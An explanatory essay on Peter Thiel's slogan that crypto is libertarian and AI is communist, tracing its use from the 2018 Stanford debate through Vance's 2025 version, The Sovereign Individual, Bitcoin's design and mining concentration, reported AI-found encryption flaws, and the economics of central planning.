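# Peter Thiel's claim that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist

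## What Thiel said in 2018 and how the line has been used since

The American investor Peter Thiel said "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist" on January 31, 2018, during a public debate with Reid Hoffman at Stanford University. He meant that cryptocurrencies spread power among their users, while artificial intelligence (AI) concentrates power among those who hold the data, above all states such as China. Thiel has since repeated the remark in several versions, and JD Vance, the US vice president, gave it a different meaning in 2025.

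Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal, hoping to free money from government control. He later co-founded Palantir, whose data-analysis software governments use for surveillance. Hoffman, who also worked at PayPal, co-founded the professional network LinkedIn. The two met in a philosophy class, according to The Stanford Daily's *Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman talk political progressiveness, inequality in Silicon Valley* (2018). In the 2016 presidential election, Thiel backed Donald Trump and Hoffman backed Hillary Clinton.

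A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is digital money without a bank behind it. Many computers keep the record of who owns what, and they follow shared rules to agree on which payments count. To spend coins, their owner needs a private key, which is a secret number. One report of the debate, crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman*, drew two political consequences from this design: nobody can confiscate coins without getting the owner's key, and people who dislike a currency's direction can copy its software and start a rival, as the makers of Bitcoin Cash did. In 2018 "crypto" meant these currencies, but in a 2020 preface Thiel extended the word to strong cryptography in general.

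Artificial intelligence is software that does things that take intelligence in people, such as recognizing a face, translating a sentence or writing a program. Most of it uses machine learning, in which engineers give a system many examples and the system adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. This takes a lot of data and computing power, and large organizations have more of both. Crypto.news gave the example of Google, which has years of records of what people search for. In January 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT, people talking about AI mostly meant systems that recognize and predict, many of which worked on data about people.

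Centralization is the concentration of control in a few hands. That control may be over data, computing power, ownership or political authority, and one can be centralized while another is not. For example, thousands of shareholders can own a company that keeps everybody's data in one place. Thiel's labels concern political authority. A libertarian wants a small state and individuals who run their own affairs. Thiel uses "communist" mainly to mean rule by a central authority that watches everyone, rather than the textbook meaning of common ownership of the economy, so his examples can include Google, a private company, alongside China.

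### The exchange at Stanford

The historian Niall Ferguson moderated the debate, which opened a series called Cardinal Conversations. Reports disagree about which of his questions drew the remark. In Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*, Ferguson asks what can be done about authoritarian regimes that use technology to clamp down on freedom. Hoffman answers that such regimes have learned to "game" the internet, and Thiel says that forces of centralization and decentralization are evident in technology and even in politics. In the crypto.news version, Ferguson asks whether American politics will remain a contest of left and right, or become one of authoritarians against democrats, or of the establishment against populists. Thiel replies that technologies do not map precisely onto such divisions, calls prediction a "treacherous business",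 and says the contest he is curious about is between centralization and decentralization.

The difference matters a little, because the line is a warning about dictatorships if Thiel was answering the narrower question, but a tentative suggestion about what politics might come to be about if he was answering the wider one. Stanford News arranged its report by theme, so it may not follow the order in which he spoke. The crypto.news account keeps more of Thiel's reasoning and seems more likely to be right, though its writer relied on other press reports.

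The wording also varies. Stanford News has "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist"; the press version on Grabien's clip page *Peter Thiel* omits the "and". The technology site CTOvision gives a fuller form, in which Thiel first says "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing" and then offers the famous line as a more ideological way to put it. CTOvision is a shaky source, since it also attributes to Thiel the phrase "optimistic, but not utopian", which both Stanford News and The Stanford Daily attribute to Hoffman. But the fuller form agrees with Stanford's paraphrase and with the way Thiel has introduced the line since. It is also much easier to defend, because the first half is a claim about how two technologies distribute control and the second restates that claim in colorful political terms.

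Thiel's evidence was that the Chinese Communist Party "hates crypto and loves AI". The idea is that a party bent on control will like technologies that strengthen its control and dislike those that weaken it. This is some evidence for his claim, particularly about crypto, because the state's hostility is hard to explain if crypto is no threat to it. The evidence is weaker for AI, which a government may want for economic growth or weapons, as democratic governments do.

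Hoffman broadly agreed, crypto.news reported, but compared crypto to "anarchy" and AI to "the rule of law". His comparison keeps Thiel's structural claim and reverses the value judgment. If nobody is in charge of a currency, nobody can undo a theft, whereas a central authority can at least apply the same rules to everyone. Thiel himself gave an example that supports the point about anarchy. In a talk the following year, he recalled that PayPal had once connected its system to e-gold, an early electronic currency backed by gold, but disconnected it after finding a lot of criminal fraud there. The comparison of AI to the rule of law is harder to accept, because the rule of law also binds rulers, and a machine that helps a government watch its citizens does nothing to bind the government. Hoffman's comparison fits worst in China, the case Thiel cared most about.

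### Thiel's restatements

At the 2019 COSM conference, a technology meeting sponsored by the Discovery Institute, Thiel related the idea to earlier predictions about computing. The transcript is in Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel* (2021). He said that in 1969 people expected the computer age to end with a few large machines in the hands of a few large companies and governments. By 1999, after the Soviet Union had fallen, they expected the internet to fragment everything into something libertarian, even anarchic. By 2019 they again expected centralization, with Google and "Google-like governments" in IBM's former role. Because most people had been wrong both times, Thiel thought a return to decentralization and privacy was "the correct thing to bet on".

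Two wrong forecasts are weak evidence that computing will swing a third time, and Thiel himself qualified the prediction. He said the swing would be slow and that nothing about it was deterministic, because people decide what to build. Also, if computing can go from centralized to open and back within fifty years, the technology cannot determine its politics very firmly. PayPal is one example, since Thiel told the same audience that electronic money, though decentralizing in theory, had enabled more control in practice, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when regulators became able to track payments more precisely.

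Thiel also gave his most explicit reason for the label in the COSM talk, where he said AI is communist because it is centralized and because "the computer knows more about you, than you know about yourself". He immediately went on to call it totalitarian, but that does not follow from centralization or from knowing a lot about people. Only a state, or somebody with a state's powers, can use that knowledge to rule. A search company may know a great deal about its users and still have no power to arrest them.

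On November 13, 2019, in the Manhattan Institute's *2019 Wriston Lecture*, Thiel asked why, if people say that crypto is libertarian, they can't say that AI is communist. He complained that people talk freely about the politics of crypto but obscure the politics of AI. The lecture was about scale, and it added to his argument the idea that more of a good thing can turn into something else. He said that a 51 percent majority is probably right and a 70 percent majority more so, but that if 99.99 percent vote the same way, you are in North Korea. He counted big data and central databases among the things that go bad as they grow, and compared the result to the eye of Sauron, the all-seeing tyrant of *The Lord of the Rings*. He also allowed that the world might end up with "some complicated, intermediate hybrid" of the two technologies, a possibility the slogan leaves out.

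In 2021 Thiel qualified both halves of the claim. Fortune (2021) reported that in April he raised the possibility that Bitcoin might serve as a Chinese financial weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Chinese Communist Party simply hates crypto. That autumn, Fudzilla quoted him as saying that AI was essentially communist, "especially in the low-tech surveillance form". This is a considerable retreat, if he meant it as one, because it moves the charge from AI in general to cameras and databases. In the same talk he said he wanted the decentralized crypto world to succeed. A commenter on Slashdot (2021) retorted that Thiel had played a substantial part in creating the reality he was warning against.

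Thiel's most careful version of the claim dates from February 2023, when ChatGPT had just changed what most people meant by AI. In *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines* (Hewitt, 2023), an interview that the radio host Hugh Hewitt published, Thiel granted that technology is "in some ways" neutral, since everything depends on how humans use it. But he argued that a technology can still lean politically. He said crypto leans libertarian, while AI leans communist because it is a means to centralize and monitor data.

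The claim that a technology leans one way is more plausible than the claim that it is that way by nature, but it is also harder to refute. A single decentralized use of AI or a single bank-like crypto exchange does not disprove it. Testing it would require weighing many uses, which Thiel did not try to do. His example was again China, where he said the state monitors everyone at all times and in all places, though he added that one must be careful not to exaggerate. Hewitt had asked him about chatbots that draft legal papers, which Thiel called probably the biggest event in technology since the iPhone. But Thiel then used examples from surveillance to make his argument about centralization, and did not say whether or how chatbots concentrate power.

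He also qualified the Chinese example. In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a partial transcript of an August 2024 podcast, he grants that large technology companies had also posed some risk that the Chinese Communist Party would lose control, so on that view the party's support for AI was never quite unconditional.

### Vance's version

Vance once worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm that Thiel co-founded. He repeated a version of the claim at the Bitcoin Conference in Las Vegas on May 28, 2025, according to *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In On Whether AI Is Communist* (Crouse, 2025). He said "you hear" that crypto is a conservative or right-leaning technology and that AI is "fundamentally a left-leaning or a communist technology", without crediting Thiel in the passage that Crouse quoted. He conceded that this might oversimplify what right and left are, but maintained that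 there was truth in it. As evidence, he said that very smart right-wingers in tech tend to be drawn to Bitcoin and very smart left-wingers to AI.

Vance's version replaces "libertarian" with "conservative", though many conservatives are comfortable with a strong state. More important, it concerns the politics of the people who build the technologies rather than the structure of the technologies. A survey of engineers could test it, whereas testing Thiel's version requires finding out who ends up controlling the data, the machines and the money. Either claim could be true without the other, because a surveillance network designed by conservatives would centralize power as much as any other, and a crypto industry full of socialists would not give a central bank control over crypto.

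Thiel had partly made this argument himself. At COSM he suggested that Silicon Valley was too enamored of AI partly because AI expressed a "left-wing centralized zeitgeist". He thought AI attracted people who favored central control because it was a centralizing tool. In the remarks that Crouse reported, Vance described the same attraction without this explanation. He urged the Bitcoin audience to stay involved in AI because what happens there will affect Bitcoin in good and bad ways. That advice is consistent with dropping Thiel's explanation, since it makes most sense if the politics of AI depends on who builds it.

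### Regulation as the danger

In December 2025 Thiel was still describing himself as averse to AI, in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025). In 2026 he focused more on the people who want to restrain it. Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, reported for CNN that at the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 30 Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV, who had called for AI regulation, of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". The word "inadvertently" suggests Thiel was arguing that rules that slow down Western companies help China, whatever the pope intends. Thiel was now applying "communist" to a call for limits on AI, whereas in 2018 he had applied it to AI itself.

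He went further in Nashville, in four lectures on consecutive Mondays from September 28 to October 19. Their subject was the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rises to power before the end of the world. In Thiel's account, this figure promises peace and safety but delivers a stagnant world state, and AI is the one promising technology for escaping stagnation. The organizers allowed no journalists, pens or notebooks, so most of what is public comes from leaks. *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* (Motycka) reports that the *Nashville Scene* had transcripts and recordings within an hour of the first lecture. Politico obtained recordings of the first two and, according to McKay (2026) in *Peter Thiel*, summarized the central thesis as the claim that government attempts to regulate AI are evil. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI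 fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that, in Thiel's view, both men were taking advantage of the public's dislike of AI, and that regulating it would bring a "one world government" closer.

Thiel was more definite about his hostility to regulation than about the theology. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) records the impression from the third and fourth lectures that he was hedging his bets, and Motycka complained in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that the promised Antichrist never appeared in some six hours of talk.

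This looks like a reversal. In 2019 Thiel thought Silicon Valley was too fond of a technology he considered centralized and totalitarian. If AI does concentrate power, limits on how companies and governments use it should protect individuals, and a libertarian should welcome at least some of them. Thiel also has money at stake. Fortune (2026) described him as an early backer of dozens of AI companies and pointed out that Palantir's government contracts depend on minimal oversight. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, applied Thiel's own description of the Antichrist to him, saying he has the wealth, influence and technology to help the state watch its citizens. None of this shows that he is wrong about regulation, but it is a reason to want his argument spelled out.

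The other reading is that Thiel has feared a single, inescapable power all along and has only changed his view of what that power might be. Fortune noted that he has spent thirty years calling the regulatory state the main obstacle to technological progress. He also made an earlier version of the Aspen argument at COSM. After disclosing that he sat on Facebook's board, he said that the best defense of the big American technology companies was that the likely alternative, Chinese firms under the control of the Communist Party, was even more centralized. His worry about stagnation is just as old. An authority strong enough to hold back AI everywhere would itself be highly centralized.

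The second reading seems the better account of the man, but it weakens the slogan. If AI centralizes power and the body that restrains AI does too, somebody has to compare the two dangers, and the reports of Thiel's 2026 remarks show him emphasizing only one. The comparison would also depend on the rule, since "regulation" covers both a ban on police face recognition, which reduces central power, and a worldwide licensing agency, which adds to it. Thiel could answer that AI only leans communist, and that it is tolerable in many competing hands but not in one. That position is coherent, and he came close to it in 2023. But it means he objects to central control of AI, by a party or a regulator, and the 2018 slogan was wrong to blame AI itself.

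## Crypto as libertarian and The Sovereign Individual

The case for calling crypto libertarian is older than Bitcoin. Thiel took much of it from *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson, a financial adviser, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times* of London. The book predicts that digital technology will free mobile, wealthy people from nation-states. According to the economist Glen Weyl, Thiel has described it as the book that most influenced his thinking. In a hostile review, *Sovereign Nonsense* (2022), Weyl calls the book a manifesto disguised as a forecast.

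### From violence to taxes

The book's argument starts with force rather than money. Davidson and Rees-Mogg hold that demographics, economics and technology, which they call "megapolitics", move history more than any government's policy does. Alexander Howard explains in Open Forum's *The rise of the 'sovereign individual'* that the most important change is in how difficult and how rewarding it is to use violence. A factory or a wheat field cannot be moved, so whoever commands the most force in the area can tax it, and the owner pays because refusing is worse. Large states do well under those conditions.

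Davidson and Rees-Mogg argue that digital technology makes coercion less profitable. Owners can move wealth abroad in a second if it consists of information, and can protect it with encryption that is easy to apply and very hard to break. An army is of little use for seizing a number that somebody has memorized. Governments therefore collect less tax for more effort. People who can work from anywhere start to compare what governments offer for the taxes they charge, and governments have to compete for them, as hotels compete for guests. In Weyl's summary, citizens eventually become customers, private firms and gangs sell protection, and 100 million "sovereigns" answer to almost nobody. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected conflict along the way between "bankrupt, desperate governments" and increasingly independent individuals.

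This argument depends entirely on the ratio between the cost of protecting wealth and the cost of taking it. If taking wealth became cheap again, the same reasoning implies that large states would return.

### Thiel's preface

In his preface to the 2020 edition, dated January 6, 2020, Thiel admits that the authors missed the rise of China, which he thinks is probably the biggest megapolitical development since they wrote. The Communist Party built its own nationalist and "profoundly statist" version of the Information Age. It also crushed Hong Kong, which the book had presented as a model of the places that would flourish. Thiel thinks China's rise raises the stakes rather than refuting the book, because the trends the authors described continue: winner-take-all economics, competition between jurisdictions, the move away from mass production, and the "arguable obsolescence" of war between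 states. Russia's invasion of Ukraine two years later is evidence against the last of these.

This defense weakens Davidson and Rees-Mogg's claim that technology outweighs policy. Thiel credits the Party's leaders with prevailing amid the technological trends through unusual long-term awareness, and he tells readers that their own actions will determine the outcome. If a determined government can do that in a country of 1.4 billion people, megapolitics is at most a pressure that governments can resist.

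He then describes two "poles". One is AI, because it might solve the calculation problem, the old objection that a central planner cannot run an economy without market prices. The other is "strong cryptography", which "holds out the prospect of a decentralized and individualized world". He states the slogan as a conditional: "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian." He adds that the future may lie somewhere between these extremes, a possibility he had already acknowledged in 2019.

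In the broader sense of cryptography, crypto also protects private messages, bank logins and medical records. This partly supports Thiel's claim, because encrypted messaging lets people organize out of the state's sight whatever happens to Bitcoin. But it also makes the "libertarian" label harder to defend, because ministries, armies and large companies rely on the same mathematics. Police looking for a dissident, for example, can protect their database with the same encryption that hides the dissident's messages.

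### How the forecasts turned out

Weyl grants that the book was right about digital currencies existing, but about little else. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected nearly all transactions to run on private ledgers that tracked bars of real gold. Bitcoin has no metal behind it, and it is scarce only because its users agree on the rules. It had not replaced ordinary money either. Weyl put all blockchain transactions in early 2022 at roughly $1 billion to $15 billion a day, compared with about a trillion dollars a day for foreign exchange involving the US dollar. Those figures are almost five years old and leave out trades that never reach a blockchain, but the gap is so wide that the comparison would hold even if they were off by a lot.

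The forecast of secession did worse. The book predicted that Belgium, Canada and Italy would break up, and that Canada's collapse would encourage separatists in the American Pacific Northwest. All three countries are still intact. Italy's Northern League, which was supposed to lead the north out of Italy, became a national party. Weyl counts Brexit as the one exception in the rich world, but it fits poorly because its supporters wanted to return powers to a nation-state.

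Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that governments would soon lose most of their power to tax and keep only per-person and consumption taxes. Weyl found that government revenue had hardly changed as a share of national income. This is his most damaging finding, because the loss of tax revenue was supposed to shrink the state. Across 24 rich countries, he also found no general decline since 2005 in how much taxes and transfers reduce inequality.

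Weyl cites the international agreement on a minimum rate of corporate tax as proof that states can still tax, but the agreement also supports the book's argument. Governments wanted a minimum because they had been undercutting one another, which is the competition for mobile wealth that the book describes. Thiel is himself an example of this competition. New Zealand gave him citizenship in 2011 under an "exceptional circumstances" clause, Howard writes, although he had spent only 12 days there. But the passport he wanted is worth having only if there is a working state behind it.

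The best defense of the book sets aside its specific dates and places and treats it as an account of a pressure on states. Twelve years before Bitcoin, it predicted that people would hold online money not issued by any government, and that states would struggle to keep their most mobile taxpayers. Weyl objects that such ideas were already common, for instance in Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, but an unoriginal prediction can still be right. The bigger problem with this defense is that it is hard to test, because steady tax revenue could mean either that the pressure is weak or that governments have so far resisted it. After more than 25 years, weak pressure seems the more likely explanation, at least for total tax revenue.

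### What a private key does

In place of a bank's permission, Bitcoin combines a signature that only the owner can produce with a ledger that everybody can check.

The owner's software picks a private key *d*, a random number of up to 78 digits. It then computes a public key, *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and *dG* means *d* copies of *G* added together by the curve's addition rule. Computing *Q* from *d* takes an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to compute *d* from *Q*. The software signs each payment with *d*, and anyone who has *Q* can check the signature without learning *d*.

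A signature shows that the owner agreed to a payment, but it doesn't stop the owner from spending the same coin twice. The shared ledger prevents this. Machines called miners collect new payments into a block and race to find a number that gives the block a sufficiently rare digital fingerprint, which takes an enormous amount of guessing. The winner earns new coins and fees. Each block contains the fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who wants to alter an old payment has to redo the work for that block and every block after it. The other computers follow whichever valid chain took the most work to build. None of these steps requires users to prove their identity or get anyone's approval.

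The libertarian argument builds on this in four steps:

1. A private key lets a person hold and send money without anyone's permission.
2. Taking that money by force costs a state more than it gains.
3. Enough people will keep enough of their wealth in this form to matter.
4. States that cannot tax such wealth will have to shrink and compete for its owners.

The claim about permission is largely true for anyone who keeps their own key and can reach the internet. This is a real change, and it may be very important to people whose government freezes its opponents' bank accounts.

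The claim about force is weaker, because a state can threaten a coin's owner with prison instead of breaking the cryptography. It can also read Bitcoin's ledger, which is public. Bitcoin uses cryptography to settle who may spend a coin, and hides rather little. In 2021 American investigators followed the ransom that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid to hackers, got hold of a private key and seized most of the coins. Moving abroad does not always help either, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The sound part of the argument seems to be that keys make it harder to coerce many people at once, though this falls well short of immunity. A court can freeze a thousand bank accounts with a few letters, but it has to find a thousand keys one at a time.

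Whether enough people will hold wealth in crypto, and whether states will shrink in response, depends more on how people use it than on its design.

### Miners, exchanges and issuers

Mining has become concentrated. Most miners join pools, which share rewards to give members a steadier income, and the pool's operator usually decides which payments go into a block. Basis Desk's *Mining Pool Centralization* (2026), an AI-generated explainer and so a weak source, says that a few operators, including Foundry USA, AntPool and F2Pool, frequently coordinate more than half of Bitcoin's computing power. The exact number changes as miners move. *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* (Brooks, 2026) reported that the exchange Binance would close its pool in November, and that this was shifting miners toward larger operators.

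An attacker with at least half of the computing power is certain to catch up with the honest miners' chain eventually, according to a calculation that Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, published in 2008. If the attacker has a smaller share, *q*, and honest miners have the rest, *p*, the chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)^*z*. From six blocks behind, that chance is about 0.6 percent with 30 percent of the power and about 30 percent with 45 percent of the power.

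A majority that acted together could therefore undo its own recent payments and spend the same coins again. It could also keep chosen people's payments out of the ledger for as long as it held together, so the freedom to send money without permission depends partly on the pools. It could not spend coins without their owners' keys or create coins beyond the agreed limit, because every other computer checks the rules and would reject a block that broke them. Pool operators do not own most of the machines, and miners who noticed an attack could leave. Foundry is American and AntPool belongs to a Chinese manufacturer, so no single government could easily command both. Mining is more concentrated than the slogan suggests, but the pools' power is narrower than a central bank's.

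Custody is a bigger problem for the libertarian argument. Many people leave their coins with an exchange, which holds the keys and owes the customer a balance, much as a bank does. When the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its customers found that they were creditors. Stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar, are even more centrally controlled. The issuers of the two largest, Tether and Circle, can freeze tokens at any address they choose. Even if a stablecoin's ledger is decentralized, one company that answers to courts and regulators controls the money.

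A libertarian can reply that nobody has to use these services, and that an exit restrains governments even if few people take it. This reply has some merit, because a government considering confiscating savings has to consider how quickly people could move them into coins whose keys they hold themselves. But the original argument depended on a large amount of wealth being outside the state's reach, and many people who could have put theirs there preferred to leave it with a company that can reset a lost password.

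The US government's Bitcoin reserve poses a different problem for Thiel's claim, because it consists of crypto that a state succeeded in taking. President Trump created the reserve by executive order in March 2025 and stocked it with coins the government had obtained through forfeiture. The reserve also weakens the evidence Thiel drew in 2018 from the Chinese Communist Party's hatred of crypto. If that hatred shows that a government feels threatened by crypto, then a government that hoards Bitcoin does not feel very threatened by it. A libertarian could reply that a state can hold Bitcoin but cannot print it, which is true, but the US government can still print dollars.

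In 2021 Thiel worried that Bitcoin might serve as a Chinese financial weapon, which points to a gap in the theory of *The Sovereign Individual*: the book assumes that all states would lose alike. A currency outside every government's control could hurt some governments much more than others, and the United States has the most to lose because it issues the world's main reserve currency. A rival state might welcome such a currency for reasons unrelated to individual freedom.

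### AI against cryptography

The libertarian argument also rests on the assumption that strong cryptography will stay strong. On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI gave a reason to doubt this. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they disclosed that each company, while testing models it had not released, had discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet users rely on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods.

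In their statement, the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that three US agencies had taken a similar position on December 2. However, one of them, the National Security Agency, separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Its guidance told them to remove several older methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use, but did not say that anyone had broken these methods.

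It is therefore not publicly known whether Bitcoin is affected. The joint statement leaves open whether the flaws touch the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common method, is at risk (remarks collected in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). His remarks strongly suggest that Bitcoin is affected, but they do not confirm it. Nine Bitcoin developers made new signatures their top priority in response to the possibility, while stating that they knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues (2026), *Joint statement on post-quantum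 signature prioritization*).

If somebody found a fast way from *Q* back to *d*, they could sign for other people's coins. Many addresses reveal only a fingerprint of the public key until the owner spends, which gives some protection. But *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) gives an estimate that about 6.26 million bitcoins, 31 percent of the supply, are at addresses whose public keys are already visible. Investors sold without waiting for details, and bitcoin fell by almost 14 percent at one point on December 3, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Two days later it was below $41,000.

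Crypto and AI are not independent, which is awkward for Thiel's claim. Cryptography is "strong" only because every known attack takes too much computation, and AI has begun to find new attacks. By Davidson and Rees-Mogg's own reasoning, if AI makes encrypted wealth easier to take, coercion becomes more profitable, and power should shift back to whoever has the best models. For now, only two companies and the officials they consult know about the flaws AI has found, as The Rupture Brief observed. This supports Thiel's fear of AI but undermines his hope for crypto.

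The damage may be temporary, since the post-quantum standards use different mathematics and early discovery gives defenders time to switch. But some of those standards rely on a kind of mathematics called structured lattices. Matishak and Martin reported that separate Anthropic research, published days before the warning, had lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, though without practical consequences for today's systems.

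The switch will be harder for Bitcoin than for a company. Anthropic and OpenAI can decide to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, but the Bitcoin developers can promise only a set of draft proposals by the end of January, and adoption will depend on users. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reported that the bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 price forecast to $100,000 and warned that decentralized governance could slow the upgrade. CoinLab's *BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity back Bitcoin post-quantum plan* (2026) reported that a nine-member consortium, which includes the asset managers BlackRock and Fidelity and the exchange Coinbase, has offered to fund, review and test the proposals. That may help, but Bitcoin was supposed to make such institutions unnecessary.

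New signatures would also protect only the coins that owners move to new addresses, and owners who have died or lost their keys cannot move theirs. If elliptic curve cryptography were broken, Bitcoin's users would have to either leave those coins to thieves or change the rules to freeze them. Bitcoin's main political promise is that nobody can take away the right to spend coins, and a freeze would mean that a majority had done so.

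## AI as communist, through planning and surveillance

People often conflate three meanings of "communist". The textbook meaning is common ownership of land, factories and other productive property. The second is central planning, in which officials rather than markets decide what an economy makes and who gets it. The third is rule by a single party that watches everyone. The Soviet Union came close to having all three. Today's China has the ruling party and the surveillance, but it also has stock exchanges, billionaires and large private companies.

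Thiel calls AI communist because of its uses in planning and surveillance. After his 2019 lecture at the Manhattan Institute, an audience member asked him why AI was communist. He replied that AI is a buzzword that can cover almost anything, but that the uses people mostly talk about involve monitoring people with large amounts of data. At the extreme, he said, a government might know enough about people to solve "Austrian Economics type problems" and make communism work, if not as an economic theory then "at least as a political theory". He did not discuss who owns the machines. He also called AI "definitely a Leninist thing", and Leninism, which is rule by one disciplined party, can tolerate a good deal of private property.

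Thiel argues that AI could let a government plan an economy and that it lets a government control a population. Either argument could be right without the other, so they need separate evidence.

### Computing a plan

The "Austrian" problems go back to the economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that a socialist government could not allocate resources sensibly. If the state owns all the steel and cement, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price. An official choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one can count the tons each needs, but cannot tell which bridge's materials would be worth more to the rest of the economy. Market prices would help because they reflect what other users are willing to pay. This is the calculation problem that Thiel mentioned in his 2020 preface.

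Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up. In a 1967 essay, "The Computer and the Market", he wrote that even this trial and error was out of date. He treated the economy as a large set of equations that a computer could solve in under a second, and the market as a slow calculating device from before the electronic age. He acknowledged that some problems might be too complex for any computer.

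The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out how complex. He treated the planner's task as a linear program, which means maximizing a weighted total of everything produced, within limits on labor, materials and machines. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* limits and a tolerated error of ε, the number of steps that the best methods he knew of might need grows in proportion to

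(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε)

If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of goods, *n*, the time grows roughly as *n*^3.5. Doubling the number of goods multiplies the time by about eleven, and a thousand times as many goods take about 30 billion times as long.

In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinguishable products. A good desktop computer in 2012 took a few minutes to plan that many quantities, and Shalizi generously assumed it could be done in one second. But a useful plan has to count the same product in two cities as two goods, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities to plan, and the one second becomes about a thousand years. A rougher plan would save very little time, because the allowed error affects the computing time only through its logarithm. Setting prices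 and leaving the rest to firms would not help either, because no known method finds the best prices faster than the best plan.

The thousand years are less of a barrier than they look. Nearly all of that time comes from the exponent, which better methods can lower, and a government would have more than one desktop computer. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song described a method whose running time grows at about *n*^2.4. On Shalizi's other assumptions, that would cut a thousand years to about six months, although the result is theoretical and nobody could simply run the method on a national economy.

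Fixed costs are harder to handle. In a linear program, the ten-thousandth diaper takes as much cloth and labor as the first. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few people are on board. The fast methods require a mathematical property called convexity, which fixed costs destroy, and no general method works well without it. Shalizi considered splitting the economy into pieces, with a separate computer planning each piece and using prices to take some account of the others. This would be much faster, but each computer would do roughly what a firm does, and the whole arrangement would resemble a market.

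### Knowing what to plan

Lange's computer also needs the right numbers, and Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, argued in 1945 that no central authority could ever have them. Some of the knowledge an economy uses is local, such as which truck is about to make a journey half empty. Some is unspoken, like a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong. And some does not exist until people trade, because a customer may not know what a thing is worth to her until she has to give up something else for it. Similarly, Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* separates knowledge from information and treats market outcomes as the product of people choosing and acting. Planners also have to deal with lies. A factory manager who expects a higher target next year has a reason to understate what the factory can make, and Shalizi knew of no good mathematical remedy.

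The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI is weakening the first two obstacles. Walmart's analysts can now learn from checkout data what only a local shopkeeper used to know, and software can pick up unspoken skills from recordings of people at work.

They model a headquarters and some local managers to work out who should own the assets, such as a chain's cafés. Ownership matters because people put in more effort when they have a stronger claim on the results. Let λ be the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs all the assets together, and α the share of that effort's value a manager could still realize without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is sure to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is a fifth, for example, this condition holds when coordination makes effort more than 60 percent more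 valuable.

If the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, however, headquarters gains nothing from owning cafés that only they know how to run, and the managers should own them. This is Hayek's argument in miniature. AI weakens it by turning such knowledge into data that headquarters can hold, and by letting headquarters keep track of more cafés. With *N* managers, of whom headquarters can follow *K*, the condition becomes

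λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With a hundred cafés and the same α, if headquarters can follow only ten of them, coordination has to make effort twelve times as valuable before the condition holds. If it can follow all hundred, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig found early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each one stocked. These cases are older than modern AI, and retail chains grew for other reasons too. Both companies also bought their supplies at market prices and lost customers if they planned badly. Soviet planners had neither guide, so a bigger Walmart is only a small step toward a planned economy.

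In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's work, Goldfarb accepts that AI might centralize power in this way. This is only a possibility, because knowledge can also move from headquarters to local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local managers may not need headquarters if its expertise becomes easy to copy. They still expect centralization to prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another.

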